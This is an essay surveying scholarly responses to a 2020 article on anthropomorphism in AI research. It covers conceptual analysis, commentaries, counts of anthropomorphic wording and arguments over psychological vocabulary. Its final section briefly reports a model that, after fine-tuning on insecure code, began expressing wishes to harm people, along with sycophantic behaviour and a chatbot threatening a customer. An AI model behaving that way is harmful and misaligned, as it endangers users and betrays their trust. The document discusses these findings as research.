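# Responses to "Anthropomorphism in AI" by Salles, Evers and Farisco

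## What the 2020 article argued

Anthropomorphism is the habit of describing or thinking of something non-human as if it had human traits. People name their cars and apologise to robot vacuum cleaners. The habit is more entrenched in artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the field's vocabulary was first used to describe people. Machines "learn", "decide" and "understand", and the most successful family of programs is called neural networks. Computer scientists and philosophers have long disputed whether such words are harmless shorthand or cause real mistakes.

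Salles, Evers and Farisco (2020) argued in *Anthropomorphism in AI* that anthropomorphism leads to real mistakes. They wrote that it permeates AI research itself, in the language of computer scientists, designers and programmers, and that this may damage both what the field knows and how people judge it ethically. The eight-page article appeared in *AJOB Neuroscience*, a journal of neuroethics (the study of ethical and philosophical questions raised by brain science) that often prints commentaries beside its articles.

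Arleen Salles, Kathinka Evers and Michele Farisco all worked at Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics and in the Human Brain Project, a large research programme with European Union funding. In *On the Contribution of Neuroethics to the Ethics and Regulation*, Farisco, Evers and Salles (2022) describe how philosophers in the project joined scientific teams, interviewed researchers, wrote papers with them, and tried to work out what "learning" means technically or what it is to "simulate brain activity". The complaint about brain-related language therefore came from people who worked with brain modellers and had some stake in the partnership going well.

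### Concepts before norms

Salles and colleagues hold that a productive normative discussion of AI, one about what people ought to do, has to include an examination of its key concepts. For example, before asking whether a care home should let a robot look after its residents, we need to ask what "looking after" someone involves and whether anything a robot does counts as that. They pick anthropomorphism as one concept that needs to be examined.

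Farisco and colleagues explain why in the later paper. They observe that official guidelines on AI tend to take words such as "intelligence", "autonomy" and "consciousness" for granted and apply them to machines, although the way people understand these words shapes the ethical debate and often biases it. They propose asking three questions in order. Does the notion apply to AI (and does AI change how we understand it)? If it applies, does it matter ethically? If it matters, what value should we put on it?

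Consciousness is their best example. If consciousness is a biological phenomenon and the biology is essential to it, nobody can build a conscious program, so there is no reason to worry about how to treat one. If consciousness instead consists in the right kind of computation, a conscious program is at least conceivable, and the worry is, as Salles and Farisco (2024) put it in *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, possibly premature but not misplaced. Two people can disagree about the ethics without noticing that they disagree about the definition of consciousness.

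The argument is weaker in other cases. A rule against leaking medical records does not depend on a theory of intelligence, and Farisco and colleagues grant that some recommendations might hold however the terms are understood. They seem to overreach in adding that conceptual analysis might show some feared threats, such as AI taking control of society, to be less imminent than others. How near a threat is depends on what the systems can do and who deploys them, which analyzing the word "autonomy" cannot settle. Still, the demand to clarify concepts first has lasted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, again treats conceptual analysis as a prerequisite for normative debate.

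### From the public to the researchers

Salles and colleagues define anthropomorphized AI as AI that people have "described and conceived as characterized by human traits". People can describe AI this way without conceiving of it this way, and the reverse. A programmer may call a network "confused" while thinking of it as a large table of numbers, and someone who avoids every human word may still believe that it has feelings. Salles and colleagues worry mostly that people who describe AI in human terms for long enough will begin to think of it in those terms, or that their readers will.

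The article looked at researchers partly because others had neglected them. A large literature already covered the public's attitudes, especially towards social robots (robots built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression), but there was much less on the words that researchers use among themselves.

A better reason, though, is that other people can hardly avoid the words researchers use. Mitja Kara, in a post for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, cites the article for the point that terms such as "learning" and "understanding" directly invite anthropomorphism, and adds that this affects the developers and policymakers who design and regulate the systems as well as the users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that experts who use intentional language beg the question. A paper that reports that a model "understands"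 a passage has assumed, without argument, that models can understand. The same slip does little damage when a layman makes it, but in a research paper the assumption can be mistaken for a finding.

### Neurons and synapses

The article gives particular attention to brain-inspired AI, meaning AI whose design or vocabulary draws on knowledge of the brain. Pär Segerdahl, a colleague of Salles, Evers and Farisco at Uppsala, explains the article's reasoning on The Ethics Blog, which he edits.

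The article starts with the psychological words people have used for machines since the field began. These words normally describe human abilities, and they stress how machines resemble people. Someone says that a machine makes decisions or solves problems as a person does, only automatically, as if that difference were minor. Brain-inspired AI adds a second set of words. Researchers speak of artificial neurons, synapses and neural networks as though they had put brain tissue into the computer. A program that "learns" resembles a pupil, and if it learns by adjusting the "synapses" between its "neurons", it also resembles the pupil's brain. Each comparison makes the other seem more natural than it would alone.

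It is worth seeing how little an artificial neuron is. It takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs of 0.2 and 0.9, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.3, the total is 0.15. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output is also 0.15. The weights correspond to synapses. A living neuron fires electrical pulses over time, and most of its synapses work by releasing chemicals. The formula represents the way a neuron combines many inputs of different strengths into one output, but omits nearly everything else about the cell.

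The argument then moves from vocabulary to the relation between neuroscience and AI. Enthusiasts say that each field needs inspiration from the other. According to Segerdahl, "Anthropomorphism in AI" warns that this idea of a close bond presupposes an anthropomorphic interpretation of AI.

"Presupposes" is probably too strong, because an engineer can copy a wiring idea from the brain without believing that the product thinks. Farisco and colleagues themselves later explained that researchers in the early 1950s borrowed from nervous systems because these were the only known systems that carried out complex computations, and they call the result productive. The larger claim, that the two fields study more or less the same kind of thing, does depend on an anthropomorphic reading.

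### The alleged consequences

Salles and colleagues argue that AI research uses human terms throughout and that ethics needs conceptual analysis. They also suggest, with reasons, that the terms do harm, but they call the consequences they identify "potential". PubMed, the American index of medical literature, lists the article as a review. Its abstract describes an analysis of concepts and language and doesn't mention any experiment on how the language affects people.

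Segerdahl reports that the overlooked harm of anthropomorphism is that it can hide the characteristics that make the technology fundamentally different from human intelligence. Using the same word for two things shows what they have in common but not how they differ. Salles and Farisco later applied this point to the word "learning". They say there is a basic analogy, since learning changes the strength of connections both in a brain and in a deep-learning system (a neural network with many layers). But people who hear that a system has learned may also credit it with experience, flexibility, and even wisdom.

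Salles and Farisco say the fundamental difference between human and machine learning lies in how far people generalise, and in the creativity that lets them solve kinds of problem they have never met. This was a judgement about the systems of 2024, and it no longer fits the strongest ones well. The case also shouldn't rest on this difference, because a better system can shrink it. The argument would be stronger if it relied on differences in how the learning happens (what a child wants, what she does with her body, how few examples she needs), which the word "learning" hides most completely.

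Salles, Evers and Farisco also worry that if researchers treat the human brain as the privileged source of inspiration for AI, they may overlook designs that have no counterpart in it, and the technology will develop more narrowly than it could have. Farisco (2021), writing alone on the same Uppsala blog, made the point more forcefully, arguing that taking the brain as the paradigm for AI risks endorsing an anthropocentrism that shows "our intellectual self-centeredness".

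This is the weakest of their claims, or at least the one that most needs support. The history that Farisco and colleagues give partly contradicts it. Early AI mostly manipulated symbols by logical rules. The expert systems of the 1970s emulated human decision-making with if-then rules, so using humans as a model did not restrict researchers to imitating neurons. Supporting the claim would require an example of a promising design that researchers neglected because it was unlike a brain, and Segerdahl mentions none.

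Neuroscience also risks adopting AI models uncritically as accounts of how the brain works. Engineers call a component a neuron because it loosely resembles one. When the network performs a task well, neuroscientists may be tempted by the name to conclude that the brain performs the task in the same way. This reasoning is circular, because it assumes the resemblance they would have to demonstrate. Salles and Farisco note that the borrowing goes in both directions, since people still describe the brain as an information-processing device.

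Salles, Evers and Farisco also give the related example of the "digital twin", a name for computer models of brain networks that help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. Such a model replicates a few specific functions, but a member of the public who hears "twin" will imagine a copy of the whole brain. The example shows how an outsider can misunderstand the term. The people who build the model presumably know its limits, so the charge that neuroscientists themselves are uncritical needs different evidence.

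The last problem is hype. In Segerdahl's summary, anthropomorphism risks encouraging irresponsible research communication, because psychological and neurological words make it sound as if the machines already worked essentially as human brains do. "Anthropomorphism in AI" describes an anthropomorphic hype around neural network algorithms. The epistemic complaint becomes an ethical one here because, as Salles and Farisco argue, the way scientists characterise their concepts affects which ethical problems get priority, what citizens think of a technology and who pays for it.

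The article apparently claims more than a potential for exaggerated hopes. Segerdahl writes that such hopes seem intrinsic to the anthropomorphic language. Taken literally, that cannot be right. "Learning" has a technical use in which it means adjusting weights to reduce a measured error, and a specialist who reads it that way has no reason to form exaggerated hopes. A reader who knows only the everyday meaning may form them from the same sentence. Press releases and grant applications constantly put such sentences in front of such readers, so the weaker claim, that the language has the potential to exaggerate hopes, is already serious.

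### One classifier in two vocabularies

An example that is not from the article helps show the effect of word choice. Suppose a team builds a program that sorts photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous.

Someone describing the network in human terms might say that it studied 50,000 photographs and learned to recognise poisonous mushrooms, that it knows a death cap when it sees one, and that it is 97 per cent sure the mushroom in this picture is poisonous.

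In technical terms, the team wrote a function with 20 million adjustable weights. It takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns two numbers that add up to 1, one for "edible" and one for "poisonous". For each of the 50,000 photographs, which experts had labelled, a training algorithm computed a penalty, −ln p, where p is the function's output for the correct label (the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.03 when p is 0.97). The algorithm then moved every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many rounds, the team froze the weights. On 5,000 photographs not used in training, the larger output matched the experts' label 96 per cent of the time. For this picture, the output for "poisonous" is 0.97.

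Suppose most of the poisonous specimens came from a museum that photographs everything on grey card. Grey pixels would then help to lower the penalty, perhaps more than gills or caps. A careful reader of the technical version can predict this, because the procedure rewards only agreement with the labels on those photographs. A reader of the human version has no reason to suspect it, because a person who has learned to recognise poisonous mushrooms can still do so when the background changes.

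"Sure" is also misleading, because an output of 0.97 does not guarantee that 97 out of 100 such pictures show a poisonous mushroom. The team would have to check that separately. "Knows" suggests some grasp of what poison is, but nothing in the program has to do with eating.

But the word "recognise" in the human version conveys that the program copes with photographs it has never processed before, from new angles and in different light, which is the whole point of building it. A description of its twenty million weights doesn't convey this. The human version is also about a quarter as long, which matters to anyone who has to write it repeatedly in a paper.

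*Deanthropomorphising NLP*, a paper on natural language processing (NLP), recommends the same kind of rewording. On this view, a language model converts one sequence of numbers into another according to its weights, rather than writing a text. The paper grants that the human term is easier, though less precise.

Describing how something works does not refute the claim that it has a skill. One could describe a mushroom expert's brain as ions crossing membranes, and she would still know her mushrooms. The technical version therefore leaves open whether the classifier really recognises anything. This is an advantage over the human version, which assumes an answer. A writer can also use a description between the two extremes. "The program agrees with the experts on 96 per cent of new photographs" is short, contains no psychology, and gives the reader most of the information she needs.

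### What the authors concede

According to Segerdahl, Salles and colleagues do not deny that AI and brain science support each other and should cooperate, and they want philosophers to help by clarifying how brains and computers differ. Speaking for himself, Farisco went a little further in 2021 and allowed that pragmatic reasons might justify using the brain as a model for AI, since in many respects it is the most efficient intelligent system known in nature. His point concerns how AI is designed and does not justify talking about it as if it were a person.

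The abstract of "Anthropomorphism in AI" ends with a call to complement practical analysis with conceptual analysis. It contains no proposal to eliminate anthropomorphic vocabulary and no claim that trying to do so would fail. Segerdahl writes that anthropomorphism "almost seems inscribed" in AI research, but he asks only for freedom from the tendency to exaggerate similarities, which a researcher could achieve while still using words like "learning". Kara, whose post draws on the article, concludes that people cannot and arguably should not eliminate anthropomorphism completely, but does not attribute that conclusion to Salles, Evers and Farisco.

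## The search for commentaries and a reply

Salles, Evers and Farisco told a whole research community that it describes its own work misleadingly, and they did so in a journal that regularly prints disagreements. *AJOB Neuroscience*, the official journal of the International Neuroethics Society, runs some papers as target articles, whose authors may publish a reply after other scholars comment in short, signed pieces called open peer commentaries. (In ordinary peer review, anonymous referees advise the editor, and readers rarely see their reports.) The publisher labels pieces "Target Article", "Article Commentary" and "Reply" on the contents page of the journal's second issue of 2024. A run of October 2026 titles on mental health chatbots, listed in The Philosophy Paperboy, an index of new philosophy papers, seem to follow the same arrangement.

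Not every paper receives commentaries and a reply. Shortly before he became the journal's editor-in-chief, Dubljević (2023) asked in *The Need for Neuro-Computational Ethics* for more target articles to start discussions. He also recommended two newer, shorter formats, "Insight" and "Policy Forum". Still, readers could reasonably expect an exchange about the 2020 article, since computer scientists and brain modellers had an obvious interest in answering it.

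### The 2020 issue

Searches found no commentary on *Anthropomorphism in AI* and no reply from Salles, Evers and Farisco. PubMed's record of the article links to no comments, and neither a web search nor a search of PubMed's open-access papers found any. The searches did not cover the publisher's pages for the article and its issue, the journal's issues after the third of 2020, or the authors' publication lists, so a commentary may still exist.

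The page numbers leave room for commentaries or a reply, since the contents of pages 96 to 112 and 120 to 134 of the volume are unknown. *Anthropomorphism in AI* fills pages 88 to 95. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Neuroscience*, by Ienca and Ignatiadis, fills the eleven pages before it and surveys the use of AI in brain medicine and the ethical safeguards it needs. *Superethics Instead of Superintelligence*, by Haselager and Mecacci, is on pages 113 to 119 and argues that people need technology that helps them act on their principles more than they need cleverer machines. An article in the third issue starts on page 135.

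Seventeen pages could hold half a dozen short commentaries, or two more articles about as long as the others in this issue. Two more articles seem likelier, because all three known articles concern AI, which suggests a themed issue of separate papers, and because PubMed normally links a commentary to the article it discusses. The website Bioethics Today tags *Anthropomorphism in AI* and the other two known articles as "Journal article", so its tags don't show which possibility is right.

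Neither neighbouring paper's abstract mentions anthropomorphism. Haselager and Mecacci do, however, give a small example of what Salles and colleagues complained about. They call humans "the smartest species on the planet" and speak of "increasingly smart systems", as if both could be measured on one scale.

The closest thing to a contemporary response is Pär Segerdahl's April 2020 post on The Ethics Blog. He calls his colleagues' discussion enlightening and raises no objection to it, so his summary hardly counts as an independent response. He stresses that similarities between people and machines can be "more verbal than real", and that the differences can teach us as much. Segerdahl offers no test for telling a verbal similarity from a real one, which a critic would have asked for.

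### A commentary on a different paper

The same three authors did receive a formal commentary in 2020, on their paper *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* (Farisco, Evers and Salles, 2020) in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. In it, they asked what to consider before giving a machine a job that a person now does, such as looking after children or old people. As in the anthropomorphism article, they wanted to clarify a concept, this time intelligence, before judging.

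Farisco and colleagues begin with the neuroscientist Gerhard Roth, who describes intelligence as an organism's ability to solve problems in its natural and social surroundings by behaving flexibly and finding new solutions. In his account, intelligence serves self-preservation and doesn't require awareness, so even a single-celled organism can have a minimal form of it. AI researchers once equated intelligence with computation over symbols, but since the 1990s they have increasingly described it as flexible interaction with an environment in pursuit of goals, which is much like Roth's account. Farisco and colleagues think an important difference remains, because a machine's goals don't come from needs and from emotions that attach value to whatever it meets, as an organism's goals do.

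They draw two practical consequences. The first is that empathy leads a carer to notice things she would otherwise miss. The second concerns abductive reasoning, by which they mean reaching an explanation that isn't the obvious one. We assume that someone crying is in pain, but it may be joy, and a baby may have no other way to express a need. A patient may be afraid of a medicine that he knows is good for him and wants to take, and a machine that monitors his pulse and blood pressure won't reveal this.

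From these cases they derive the criterion that if a machine lacks features that people consider ethically valuable in an activity, we need to address that lack before letting it replace a person, whether or not the machine is intelligent. This is sensible, but it makes the long analysis of intelligence less important than they suggest. Although the analysis helps to find the missing features, a hospital could apply the criterion without defining intelligence, by asking what good nursing requires and whether the machine provides it.

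Part of the contrast is also out of date. Farisco and colleagues wrote that AI could not make abductive inferences, but current language models readily suggest several reasons why a child might be crying. The point about emotion remains more convincing, since naming the reasons is different from caring about the child. Segerdahl highlighted this point when he wrote about the paper in September 2020, asking whether we can let a cute kindergarten robot "comfort" children who have hurt themselves.

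Farisco and colleagues then argue that a moral agent must at least be able to choose and act autonomously, and that something must have interests to deserve moral consideration. They see neither in AI so far. They doubt that teaching a machine right from wrong would make it a moral agent, if a moral agent is someone who can give reasons for what she does. They allow that a machine might acquire a kind of moral reasoning unlike ours, but consider this improbable at present. They also think that machines doing supposedly human work may make people uneasy about what is special about being human.

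### Would a moral machine threaten us?

The commentary, *The Human Side of Artificial Intelligence*, is by Matthew Butkus of McNeese State University in Louisiana. Butkus accepts the call for caution but questions several of the premises.

Butkus starts with the paper's description of how AI functions, which is by perceiving through sensors, reasoning or deciding on the data, and acting. He thinks the description should also require the reasoning to be appropriate to its context. Having worked in behavioural health, he has met plenty of people who process information and reach conclusions that don't fit the situation. Small children do the same. His example of a failure is a program that recommends the horror film *The Human Centipede* to someone who has watched *A Bug's Life*. He admits that the paper discusses context, but later and less clearly than he would like.

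His more interesting objection is that making machines more like us, the natural remedy for what Farisco and colleagues say machines lack, could also give them our faults. People make snap judgements, respond to how someone frames a question, favour their own group and go along with it to avoid conflict. Much of this comes from the same socialisation that gave us empathy. If engineers leave out the social and emotional parts, the machine's moral conclusions may differ radically from ours.

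Butkus does not think that pure rationality would be safe either. A machine that only maximised total benefit could approve experiments on unwilling people for the good of the majority, and one that only followed rules might always tell the truth, however cruel. Users can also manipulate a system that learns from human behaviour into repeating the worst things people say. He therefore offers no method for building a good artificial agent, but he denies that human cognition is obviously the right model for one.

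His main disagreement with the paper follows from this and has two parts. The first is whether machines could develop a morality of their own. Butkus sees no clear reason to call this unlikely. He points out that learning systems have already developed novel languages, so presumably they could also develop their own schemes for deciding what to do, which we could express as rules or moral principles. These needn't resemble human ones.

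Butkus moves too quickly from invented languages to moral principles. A program that invents a better code has found a new way to reach its target, but a morality of its own would have to concern which targets are worth reaching. Butkus mentions that a machine might choose what to optimise, but he gives no example of one that has. He also doesn't show that such a machine could give reasons for its choice, which Farisco and colleagues require of a moral agent. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Butkus argues that artificial moral agency is conceivable, and Farisco and colleagues had already said that nobody can rule it out in theory and called it improbable only as the technology stood.

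The second part is about how such machines would affect the way we see ourselves. Butkus expects no serious crisis. People once thought that tool use, complex language and emotional lives were uniquely human, then found them in other animals, and do not seem to resent the animals for it. Science fiction has also accustomed audiences to sympathetic artificial characters, such as Data in *Star Trek*. He concedes that this last argument is not strong, since enjoying a television series is different from encountering such a machine in real life. He even suggests that meeting a truly alien moral reasoner might help people overcome their prejudices against one another.

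The animal comparison is better than the one with television, but Farisco and colleagues were worried about machines taking over activities, such as nursing, that people have thought require human qualities, and animals are not doing that. Butkus also answers a stronger claim than they made. He speaks of an "ontological crisis", a crisis about what kind of beings we are, while they predicted uncertainty and unease and said that these would not necessarily call for a new definition of humanity.

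His reassurance also covers only self-understanding. He grants that a machine with its own principles might treat humanity as one more variable in a calculation. So even if he is right that artificial moral agents wouldn't damage our sense of who we are, they could still harm us in other ways.

Butkus is, if anything, more sceptical about using machines for care work than Salles, Evers and Farisco. He asks why anyone would want to replace direct human contact, and doubts that a predicted shortage of carers is reason enough. He cites surveys in which Americans were both worried about care from machines and willing to accept it, while people in Japan were considerably more willing. But patients may not trust a machine carer if they don't believe it can form a real bond with them, and he expects people to trust machines more easily when they analyse information.

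Farisco and colleagues do not seem to have answered him. Both pieces belong to *Brain-Based and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection that grew out of a workshop in Chicago in May 2018. *Shaping Ethical Futures in Brain-Based and Artificial Intelligence Research* (Hildt, Laas and Sziron, 2020), the editorial that introduced the collection in August 2020, discusses eight articles and six commentaries. These and the editorial make up all fifteen items in the collection. None is an authors' reply, so the format apparently did not include responses to commentaries. Farisco and colleagues may have published an answer elsewhere.

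The exchange touches the argument about anthropomorphism only indirectly. Butkus gives Salles, Evers and Farisco another reason not to treat the human mind as the privileged model for AI, namely that it has serious faults. But he does not object to describing AI in human terms and does so freely, as when he calls self-learning systems "contextually naïve". A naïve person lacks experience and may grow out of it. The word suggests the same of a program, but the trouble may be that nothing in the program's training rewards attention to context.

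The editors, Hildt and colleagues, come closer to the question of vocabulary. They warn that using one word, such as "intelligence", for both people and AI can be very misleading, whether the writer overlooks the problem or silently assumes two meanings. They want researchers to question such transfers of terms and look for more adequate descriptions. They also want writers to explain how they use their terms, but they don't want the search for correct definitions to become a "maze of definition stalking" that stifles new ideas.

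## Whether researchers can or should avoid human terms

Advising researchers to look for more adequate descriptions of AI makes sense only if they could use them. If nobody could describe a language model without words like "understand", objecting to those words would be pointless. Even if researchers could avoid the words, doing so might be a mistake if the words help people discover things.

### Counting the words

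In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Matthew Shardlow and Piotr Przybyła tried to measure how often researchers describe language models in human terms. They took the first 100 abstracts from the 2022 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Ninety referred to language models, and 36 of those, or 40 per cent, used anthropomorphic terms.

One of the two authors classified the wording, which they admit was subjective. They flagged statements that a model "understands", "knows" or "reasons", but also that it "solves" a problem or "uses" a technique, because the researcher is the one applying the technique. They consider "We trained the model" not anthropomorphic and "The model learnt the data structure" ambiguous, since it is correct but a layman could take it to describe a human ability. They class "We taught the model how to understand" as explicit anthropomorphism,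 which they want researchers to avoid. They accept ambiguous wording if the writer explains it well enough.

Shardlow and Przybyła's list of anthropomorphic terms includes "solve" and "respond", which sets a low bar. We can say that a filter solves the problem of dust without crediting it with a mind. They infer the need to avoid such terms partly from an argument that current language models cannot be conscious. The argument rests on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly the parts of a system affect one another. Even if that argument is right, "solve" and "respond" don't imply consciousness, so the inference fails for much of their list.

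Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, automated the counting. Their program hides the name of the software in a sentence and asks a small language model which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

A = ln(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

If "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.06 and "it" gets 0.02, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. In a random sample of sentences, the average was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as "he" and "she" together, so the typical sentence about software still reads as if it were about a thing. But across some 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, the average rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than the rest.

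In a more recent study, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) counted abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. The share of such abstracts rose from 34 to 40 per cent among 158,847 computing papers from 2023 and 2024, and from just over 40 to 48 per cent among papers on large language models (LLMs).

By the same measure, only 11 per cent of abstracts in the ACL's archive were anthropomorphic in 2022, the year for which Shardlow and Przybyła found 40 per cent. The archive covers more than one conference, but much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. A model that "uses a technique" can naturally be called "it", so the automatic score would not count that phrase as anthropomorphic. The score is also inconsistent across collections, since "achieve" is typical of human-sounding sentences in one and of the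 opposite in another. The upward trend is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

### Common is not the same as unavoidable

These figures show how researchers write by default. To show that a term is unavoidable, someone would have to try replacing it and find that the reader loses something important. If anything, the counts suggest that researchers can often avoid human terms, since 54 of the 90 abstracts contain none. Cheng and colleagues also found that papers on statistical methodology scored among the lowest. Machine learning uses many of the same tools, so some of this difference must be convention.

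Individual sentences are easy to fix. Cheng and colleagues suggest writing that a model's performance is poor on some task instead of that it "struggles". Human terms are harder to avoid when they are part of the method. Cheng and colleagues describe a "double bind" in which people get better results from language models by writing instructions such as "think step by step", so using the systems requires anthropomorphizing them. This is a problem for users more than for authors, who can report an instruction without endorsing it. The term "machine learning" is harder still to avoid because it is the name of the field.

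Salles, Evers and Farisco never asked for a ban on human terms, so these objections do little to weaken their position. In a 2024 paper, Salles and Farisco propose "responsible conceptualization", which means clarifying a science's concepts to improve both the research and the ethical debate about it. Specialists in the ethics of neuroscience and of AI would work together on notions like intelligence and autonomy, and explain how each field uses them and why. Salles and Farisco add in a footnote that this could form part of conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts. They write there of adapting or improving concepts, which suggests that they don't want to abolish the terms.

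Their proposed "overarching definition" of shared terms, meant to hold across disciplines, could hide the differences they want people to notice. A definition of "learning" broad enough for both a child and a network might require only that experience or data change later performance. Two clearly labelled definitions would serve them better. Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre are less worried about borrowed terms. In an article summarised by the Social Science Research Council, they warn that exchanging vocabulary between AI and brain science causes confusion in both fields, but they expect technical meanings to lose their misleading associations as knowledge advances, which may well happen among specialists.

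### Bees, rats and shared features

In *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018) defended anthropomorphism two years before "Anthropomorphism in AI" appeared. They write mostly about animals. They argue that anthropomorphism would be a logical mistake if it meant believing that a thing is human, but that people rarely believe this. Someone who calls her phone exhausted knows that it is a phone and is claiming only that it shares certain features with a tired person. Other metaphors are selective in the same way, as when the word "spaceship" carries over the idea of a long, self-sufficient voyage but not the sea.

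They also argue that the human mind is the one we know best, so it makes sense to use it as a model, derive hypotheses from it and test them. They call this "constructive anthropomorphism", a term from the biologists Arbilly and Lotem. One of their examples comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Researchers at the Yerkes Laboratories spent two years trying to study animals' temperament without any anthropomorphic description, and ended up with an almost endless list of specific acts in which nobody could find any order. Openly human concepts gave them a usable guide to the animals' behaviour.

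Their best example is Jaak Panksepp's claim that rats laugh. He had noticed that rats chirp at around 50 kHz when they seemed to be in positive emotional states. Later research found that rats also chirp this way when someone tickles them, and when researchers electrically stimulate brain circuits for positive emotion that most mammals share. Karl von Frisch met similar resistance when he interpreted the "dance" of honey bees as a code for the location of food. Critics said that the bees simply followed smells, but newer work found that the dance is even more flexible than he thought.

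The point about shared features is correct, but it doesn't answer Salles, Evers and Farisco's worry that human words hide differences. This can happen even when nobody thinks the machine and the human are the same. Nobody mistakes the mushroom classifier for a mycologist, but its owner still can't tell from the word "recognise" which features of human recognition it shares. Bruni and colleagues acknowledge the risk of attributing too many human features to things. They even call anthropomorphism "literally wrong", which is odd given the example of the rats, because if rats really do laugh, it isn't wrong to say so.

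Panksepp's word was justified because it led to predictions that could have failed, such as that rats would chirp when tickled. He also had some reason to expect a common mechanism in rats and people because they share ancestry, whereas software shares none with us. This defence therefore covers researchers who use a human word to design an experiment, but not those who only state in an abstract that a model "understands".

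Salles and Farisco come surprisingly close to this position. Their 2024 paper considers, besides the biological and computational views of consciousness, a view on which consciousness has several dimensions and engineers might replicate some of them. Someone who says that a machine has one of these dimensions but lacks the others is claiming that it shares features with humans, and specifying which ones.

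### A doctor's case for replacement

In *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Alan Fraser (2026), of the University Hospital of Wales, wants doctors to replace much of this vocabulary. He accepts that it is too late to change the general use of "artificial intelligence", but thinks doctors could still choose more specific terms. They would call a large language model a statistical tool for predicting text, and a neural network a mathematical model that predicts outputs from inputs. He argues that human terms make doctors less critical and so may affect their patients. He also coins "logimorphism", from the Greek for software, to mean attributing human qualities to software, though it is hard to see what this adds to "anthropomorphism".

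His most persuasive example is a network that Hill and colleagues trained to predict from knee X-rays who avoids eating refried beans, which it did with moderate accuracy. A doctor who believes that the network has learned to read X-rays will be baffled by this. The plainer description of it as a program that finds statistical associations will lead her to a better question, which is what else in the images might go with diet.

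Fraser is less convincing when he corrects other people's definitions. A European Union expert group wrote that an AI system has a "reasoning module" at its core, and he replies that the system calculates but does not reason "in a human sense". The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that it is likely to achieve what it wants, and Fraser replies that machines don't want anything. But a chess program can have winning as its goal in a clear technical sense. Fraser has shown that "reason" and "want" also have a human sense, and the experts might agree with that.

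Fraser also has no direct evidence for the medical harm. The studies he collects show that language models make mistakes, some of them dangerous, but not that a doctor made a worse decision because someone wrote "reasons" instead of "calculates". He himself lists the influence of the systems' linguistic style on medical thinking as a topic for research. Some of his evidence even supports using the tools. In one study of patients with suspected heart muscle disease, cardiologists made errors in 24 per cent of assessments when working alone and 13 per cent when a language model assisted them. Calling such tools "mindless machines", as he does, could make doctors trust them too little.

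His own prose also shows how hard the reform would be. He writes that language models "plagiarize" their training data and that AI assistants "admitted mistakes" they had not made. He compares networks with brains by counting connections, and puts GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 1.2 per cent of the human total. That percentage uses the lowest of his estimates for the brain (the highest would give about 0.2 per cent). More importantly, the comparison relies on the analogy he wants readers to give up, because it treats a numerical parameter as the counterpart of a synapse.

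### Words that predict behaviour

Some researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, defend the use of psychological terms. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recommend anthropomorphic reasoning because they find that it helps predict what AI assistants do.

Marks and colleagues begin with how developers build an assistant. A language model first trains on a huge amount of text by predicting what comes next. That text might include a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, and David secretly wants the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants. In this way it learns to simulate many characters. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", which refines one of these characters. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network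 itself, but they say it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as it is with a character in a novel.

Their main evidence concerns how training in one area changes behaviour elsewhere. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people, which the code never mentions. The result makes sense if one asks what sort of person would slip security holes into someone else's program, because a malicious person might do that and also want to harm people. The same reasoning explains why the effect disappears when the model trains on the same code but the user explicitly asks for it to be insecure, since writing it is then no longer a sign of malice.

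This is a good explanation, but it did not predict the two results, which other researchers had already reported. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* offers some evidence of prediction in this stricter sense. It describes patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. These patterns become active before the model produces its response and predict which trait the response will display. The word "sycophantic" is informative even if the prediction comes from the pattern, because Marks and colleagues report that some internal patterns respond strongly to ordinary text in which people are sycophantic or sarcastic, and that artificially strengthening these patterns makes the Assistant behave the same way.

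Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject this whole vocabulary. They published a month before Marks and colleagues and were not responding to them. They object to "think", "recognize" and "reasoning", and even to "ignore", because ignoring something requires the ability to pay attention. They argue that performing well on a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and saying what it is "good for" instead of "good at".

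They also revive a test that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in 1976. He complained about programmers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He wrote that they should call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

McDermott's test gives a mixed result when applied to the insecure code. A researcher who says only that the training strengthened G0034 has no more reason to expect threats against people than bad spelling. The word "malicious" gives her that reason. But she could make the same prediction by saying that the model now produces more text of the kind that malicious people write, which attributes the malice to the people and characters in the training data rather than to the model. Ibrahim and Cheng favour something similar, the "role-play" metaphor of Murray Shanahan and colleagues, which uses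 psychological words for the part that the system plays.

The phrase "good for" is useful to a hospital deciding what to buy, but much less useful to someone investigating why a chatbot threatened a customer, because nobody was using the chatbot to make threats. On this point, Marks and colleagues have the stronger argument.

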